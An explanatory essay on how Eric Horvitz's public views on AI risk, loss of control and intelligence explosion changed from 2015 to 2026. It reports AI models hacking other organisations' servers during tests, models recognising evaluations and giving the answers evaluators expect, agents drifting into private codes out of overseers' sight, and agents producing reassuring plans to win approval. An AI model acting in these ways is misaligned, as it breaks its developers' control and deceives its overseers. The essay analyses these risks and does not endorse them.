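A month later Horvitz published the essay in which he recalled being awestruck. It introduced the *AI Anthology*. For that collection, he had given 20 experts early access to GPT-4 and asked them how such technology might help humanity flourish and how society could best guide it. In the essay he worried about malicious actors, jobs, credit for artists and "unknown futures that we cannot yet envision", but did not mention extinction or loss of control. He recommended "maintaining an optimistic perspective".

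The essay's own citation dates it to 30 May. On the same day the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. The *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the world to make a "global priority" of reducing the danger that AI could cause human extinction, which it puts in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz is listed as a signatory, as are Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so there is little reason to doubt that he agreed to it.

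Horvitz appears never to have explained in public why he signed the statement. He did not mention it in his June 2024 essay or on *Pioneers of AI*. In November 2023, six months after signing, he went on Microsoft's WorkLab podcast and discussed how AI could help people thrive. The company's summary of the episode, *Eric Horvitz on the Possibilities of Generative AI for Human Thriving* (2023), does not mention the statement. Any account of his reasons is therefore a guess based on what he said before and afterwards.

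Horvitz may have changed his mind in May 2023, but if so, he had changed it back within a year. He had told Mathews that AI was "going faster than we thought", and other researchers were becoming more worried that spring. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. But Horvitz had known GPT-4 for at least half a year when he called takeover his least concern, so his first sight of it cannot explain a change in the following weeks. In early 2024, in *Human Flourishing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of the medical podcast The Doctor's Art, he said, "I'm continuing to call them rough edges versus catastrophes", because human beings "will always remain as overseers in control of these technologies".

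It is also possible that he signed with human misuse in mind. The sentence deliberately names no mechanism. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Kevin Roose in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that he had kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and the remedies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), the centre's eight categories of danger included AI-designed chemical weapons and personalised disinformation, which was what Horvitz feared most.

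Disinformation, however, is unlikely to kill everyone. In the press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use and misinformation among the "immediate" risks, separate from the possibility that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence". Horvitz signed the sentence but not the press release, so he was free to interpret the sentence more broadly. But he would have had to be thinking of something much deadlier than the misuse he had described to Mathews, such as an engineered disease. Biological weapons were later one of his two main concerns on *Pioneers of AI*, but he had not mentioned them in the Fortune interview.

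Or he may have thought extinction very unlikely but still worth a great deal of effort to prevent. In October 2015 he and Dietterich had asked computer scientists to investigate loss of control even if they judged the risk "very small and far in the future". A small probability can justify this work if the harm is large enough. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths, not counting people who would have lived later. (Horvitz has given no such figure.) Someone who accepts this reasoning can rank extinction as the least likely harm and still make preventing it a high priority.

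This would explain how he could give the interview and sign the statement without changing his opinions, but it is a slightly strained reading of his words. When people say what concerns them least, they usually mean the stakes as well as the odds, and a "global priority" is far more than the further study that he and Dietterich had wanted.

Signing the statement did not always mean agreeing with all of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed any risk of human extinction. He had agreed with the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war but paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He also agreed with three critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody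 could yet foresee.

The explanation that Horvitz changed his mind has the least support. The other two are compatible. He probably thought a catastrophe was unlikely, but could imagine people using AI to cause one and found the sentence loose enough to sign. His remark that humans will always stay in control suggests he had misuse in mind, since taken literally it rules out a catastrophe caused by AI escaping human control. But he was making a hopeful forecast on a podcast, and it would be unwise to treat it as proof.

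### Were the signatories advertising?

The statement drew suspicion at once, much of it directed at company executives. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in the position of OpenAI's Sam Altman. After the statement came out, a commentator in Undark, a science magazine, likewise argued that if the public believes a technology could end human existence, it will also believe that the people building it are doing important work. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer, who called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" and pointed to global warming and nuclear weapons as real dangers.

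Others suspected that the companies were hedging. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the centre's funding opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this with social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then had a say in the laws. Natasha Lomas, whom Salon also quoted, objected that the statement urged policymakers to reduce risk instead of demanding a pause. Her point has some force in Microsoft's case. Its leaders had rejected a pause, which would have required the company to give something up, and two of its most senior scientists and engineers then endorsed a sentence with no specific demands.

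In response to the charge of distraction, Hendrycks told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI and start addressing future catastrophes too. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who gave warnings in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. He described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. He left out specific policies so that a list of 30 proposals would not dilute the message.

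Outsiders cannot easily check Hendrycks's account of private fears, and it does not rule out a commercial motive, because people can sincerely fear something and also profit from saying so. The number of signatories with nothing to sell is better evidence against the marketing theory. They included Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, the climate writer Bill McKibben and many university professors. Their signatures do not show, however, that every executive who signed lacked a commercial motive.

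The theory that warnings about AI are a form of advertising fits Horvitz poorly. He could have told Fortune's business readers that Microsoft's technology was terrifyingly powerful, but he told them that such talk was science fiction. He promoted GPT-4 by praising its brilliance and benefits, and seems not to have publicized his signature afterwards. It is harder to rule out that he signed as a hedge, because a careful executive might want his name on record under a vague sentence without drawing attention to it. But he had put loss of control on Stanford's research agenda in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter on safety research in January 2015.

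## What has he warned about since 2024?

In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), writing as the founder and leaders of AI100, made ten recommendations for AI research and policy. Under the heading of catastrophic outcomes, they asked researchers to simulate and "red team" threats from both malicious and well-intentioned uses of AI. Their examples were the use of AI to design pathogens that spread quickly, and developments that end in "inescapable dependencies" on AI or "irrevocable losses of human control". The extinction statement that Horvitz had signed less than a year earlier, in May 2023, did not describe how AI might cause a catastrophe.

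The 2024 paper uses a strong word, "irrevocable", and leaves out the qualification Horvitz and Dietterich made in October 2015, that the risk might be very small and distant, but it doesn't estimate the risk either. The paper also seems inconsistent with the podcast from early 2024 on which Horvitz said that human beings would always remain in control. Perhaps he thought a loss of control was worth preparing for even though he didn't expect it. His three co-authors may also have been more worried than he was.

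They proposed laws to keep powerful AI systems out of use unless the systems met "standards of due diligence". This was a firmer proposal for regulation than anything he had told Fortune.

Two months later Horvitz published his own essay, *A Moment in Time for AI*, which left out loss of control. His list of recognised risks covered the integrity of information, biosecurity, fairness, reliability, privacy and security. He added what he called "deep currents", the slow effects of AI on work, education, the arts and people's sense of dignity and agency.

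On the science, he worried in the essay that neural networks' abilities were emerging "faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". Researchers had to study the networks by experiment, much as biologists study nervous systems. He hoped that over the next decade they would connect their observations with established theories of inference and action. In 2024 he still treated this gap in understanding mainly as an interesting opportunity for science.

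### Talks at MIT and Stanford

By October 2025 Horvitz had experimental evidence for one of his fears. He told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that his team had set out to fool a biotech company's screening system, and that the system had marked AI-generated variants of a toxin as safe. According to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025), a government official suggested calling the result "the first zero-day for AI and biosecurity" and not distributing the team's paper. (A zero-day is a security flaw that attackers could use before anyone has had time to fix it.) The team held the paper back.

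This is solid evidence by the standards of the debate, because the researchers successfully attacked a working defence. But it concerns misuse, which requires a person who wants the toxin.

In the same talk he worried that AI was weakening people's agency and creativity. Writers stay in charge when a tool suggests changes to an essay, but not when it writes the whole essay. He also said that current systems could not accurately infer what people want or make decisions for them.

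At Stanford's business school in February 2026, he said AI would change the "trajectory of human existence". He expected society to take decades to absorb it, as it had with steam power and electricity. Much of the conversation was about deepfakes, and he mentioned a Microsoft study of how people might cast doubt on genuine footage by misusing the tools that certify recordings.

When an audience member asked Horvitz about the most important open questions in assessing safety, he replied that at some point the companies producing AI models "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) took him to mean that the companies cannot guarantee that everything their customers do is safe.

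The comparison works for a hospital that installs a model without testing it on its own patients, a mistake he warned against that evening. It works less well for a danger that arises inside the AI company, because an electricity company is responsible for its own power station even though it is not to blame for a customer's faulty toaster.

He spoke most directly about AI that improves AI in April 2026, on The Minor Consult, a podcast by Lloyd Minor, dean of Stanford's medical school. He said people had often treated "recursive self-improvement" as speculation or fiction, then added, "We're seeing that now." He said developers were putting a significant share of their AI resources into making AI better, and he expected this to bring bigger jumps than human scientists had achieved when they guided the work more closely. He wanted developers to treat keeping AI intelligible as "a first class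 goal" and to keep human scientists in the loop.

Horvitz was not announcing an intelligence explosion. AI can help improve AI for years without the process running away, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. But he did not repeat to Minor the argument he and Dietterich had made in 2015, that the limits of computation made a runaway process implausible.

He called the main challenge of the era an "asymmetry of speed", in which the technology advances in sudden leaps while governments and other institutions respond in small steps. Even so, he described himself as in "a state of guarded optimism". He was encouraged that doctors, policymakers and even historians were now discussing the "rough edges" of AI together. He thought AI might add decades of healthy life, and in February he had predicted cures or long-term treatments for Alzheimer's disease within the current generation's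 lifetime. His greatest hope was that people hundreds of years from now would look back on a time when humanity had thought hard about how to work with these tools and succeeded.

### The *Science* editorial

In June 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published "A narrowing window to understand AI", an editorial in the journal *Science*. They warned that without sustained effort people might come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". Two years earlier Horvitz had given scientists a decade to close the gap in understanding, but he now thought the chance to do so might pass.

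TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that Horvitz and West thought even partial understanding useful, especially if it exposes risks before they become too deeply embedded to undo. They did not expect anyone to understand every parameter. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), a blog essay about the editorial, proposes a practical test of whether a system is intelligible. People should be able to find out, for example, what the system optimises, what it cannot know and who is responsible if its advice does harm.

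Horvitz and West's most direct concern in the editorial is AI systems that design and refine other AI systems. They wrote that these cycles can outpace human understanding and "unfold in high-dimensional spaces that resist intuition", meaning that a design depends on too many quantities at once for anyone to picture. They called the result operational opacity, where engineers can see that a new system performs better but not why.

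Suppose a team can properly examine ten design changes a month, and its AI agents begin to make a hundred. After a year, the system contains more than a thousand changes that no person has understood, with later changes built on earlier ones. If the team then finds a dangerous behavior in the system, it may not know which changes to reverse. Horvitz and West wanted AI systems that contribute to their own development to also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

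Horvitz and West were also concerned that as AI agents exchange more messages across larger networks, their communication may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. For example, two purchasing agents might shorten their messages to save time until an auditor with the complete record cannot tell what they agreed. Horvitz and West called this interactional opacity. They recommended studying such networks closely and encouraging forms of communication that people can follow. But encouragement may not be enough. If a private code is faster, a company that insists on plain language will be at a disadvantage unless its competitors have to do the same.

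They also worried that an agent that stays with a person for a long time could learn "not only preferences but also latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty" and the need to belong. But eight months earlier Horvitz had told his MIT audience that AI could not accurately infer preferences, so the editorial is probably a forecast about agents that have had longer to learn.

Human guidance is vulnerable because the agent has also learned about the person giving it. An agent rewarded for getting its plans approved might learn that its supervisor more readily approves plans that sound reassuring. It would then produce such plans without any intention to deceive. In *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, Horvitz and West feared that systems built to win engagement or approval would gradually weaken people's curiosity, scepticism and resistance.

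Testing may be a less reliable substitute for understanding with AI than with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials had shown what it did, and aspirin works the same way in a trial as outside one. Horvitz and West warned that AI models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is evaluating them, and might give the responses that evaluators expect. They therefore wanted developers to supplement standard benchmarks with tests that are closer to real use.

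This answer also raises a problem for one of their remedies. If a model can give evaluators the answers they expect, it can do the same when explaining how it redesigned another model. Its explanations are useful only if people can check them independently, for instance by using them to predict how the new system will behave and then testing those predictions. Such checks take time, and the engineers are short of it.

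Horvitz and West described a "more subtle" possibility, that people would "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that people may put less critical effort into a task when they have great confidence in an AI tool. That suggests the loss of interest could begin with systems that work well.

The passages quoted by TechRadar and the blog essay do not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "loss of control". But a system that people depend on and cannot effectively guide is close to what loss of control means, and to the "inescapable dependencies" of the 2024 paper. In this account, control can be lost without a machine seizing power. People keep using systems they could once have understood and corrected, until they have lost that knowledge and cannot manage without the systems. That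 is why Horvitz and West described a window and not just a problem that gets harder.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Horvitz and 21 co-authors published a paper on the intelligence explosion, an idea the 2009 panel had doubted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considered what might follow if AI took over AI research and development (R&D). The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the group's view that the world is not ready.

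GovAI, the research institute where Alan Chan works, published a summary under the paper's title. GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. A company could run many copies of an AI that does research at once, which might add the equivalent of millions more people, and these copies could build better successors. GovAI calls the evidence preliminary but wants heads of government to prepare.

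In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the Chinese journalist Dong (董) explained the calculation behind the warning. The calculation depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when researchers double the total work they have put into it. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

AI's self-improvement speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount it does grows in proportion to its efficiency. Each doubling of the accumulated research then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so AI keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly. If *r* is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and if it is 1.9, 46% less, so the process speeds up until something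 stops it. Dong reports that, with returns like these, full automation might make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Dietterich and Horvitz lacked this kind of measurement in 2015. However, the new estimates come from research done by people, and the calculation assumes that similar returns would continue after automation. They might not if millions of automated researchers had to wait for a limited number of computers to run their experiments.

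Automation is also incomplete. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's R&D with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If that work had previously taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, R&D would go about 1.35 times as fast. For R&D to go ten times as fast in this way, AI would have to do 90% of the work. This estimate is crude because AI also helps with the remaining work and can do research that nobody had time for. But it shows that even a sharp rise in AI's share of the work need not mean runaway progress.

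Horvitz was therefore right when he said in April that AI was helping to improve AI on a significant scale. These figures do not show whether the loop will accelerate without further human effort. We also cannot tell how likely he thinks an intelligence explosion is from the fact that he is one of 22 authors.

### Agents that broke into other organisations

In January 2015 Horvitz expected people to keep control of AI because they would be "very proactive" in how they deployed it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model still in testing, had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

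Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. This makes the incidents weaker evidence that AI can defeat determined efforts to contain it, but it should not reassure anyone who, like Horvitz, was relying on people to be careful.

Strictly speaking, his forecast was about deployment, and some of these models were still being tested. But that exposes a limit in the safeguards he has favoured. He told Minor that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board for significant deployments, and the law he and his colleagues proposed in 2024 was also about deployment. A check at that stage comes too late if a model can break into another company's servers while its developers are testing it.

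The disclosures do not show a lasting loss of control. Veiga describes no case in which developers were unable to stop a model. He also quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide. The report found early signs in current systems of some abilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one. It called the likelihood and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more alarmed, saying in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

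The incidents so far have weakened Horvitz's reason for expecting people to keep control more than they have weakened the expectation itself. They fit better with the warning he and Dietterich gave later in 2015 about connecting even a fairly unintelligent system to the wrong things.
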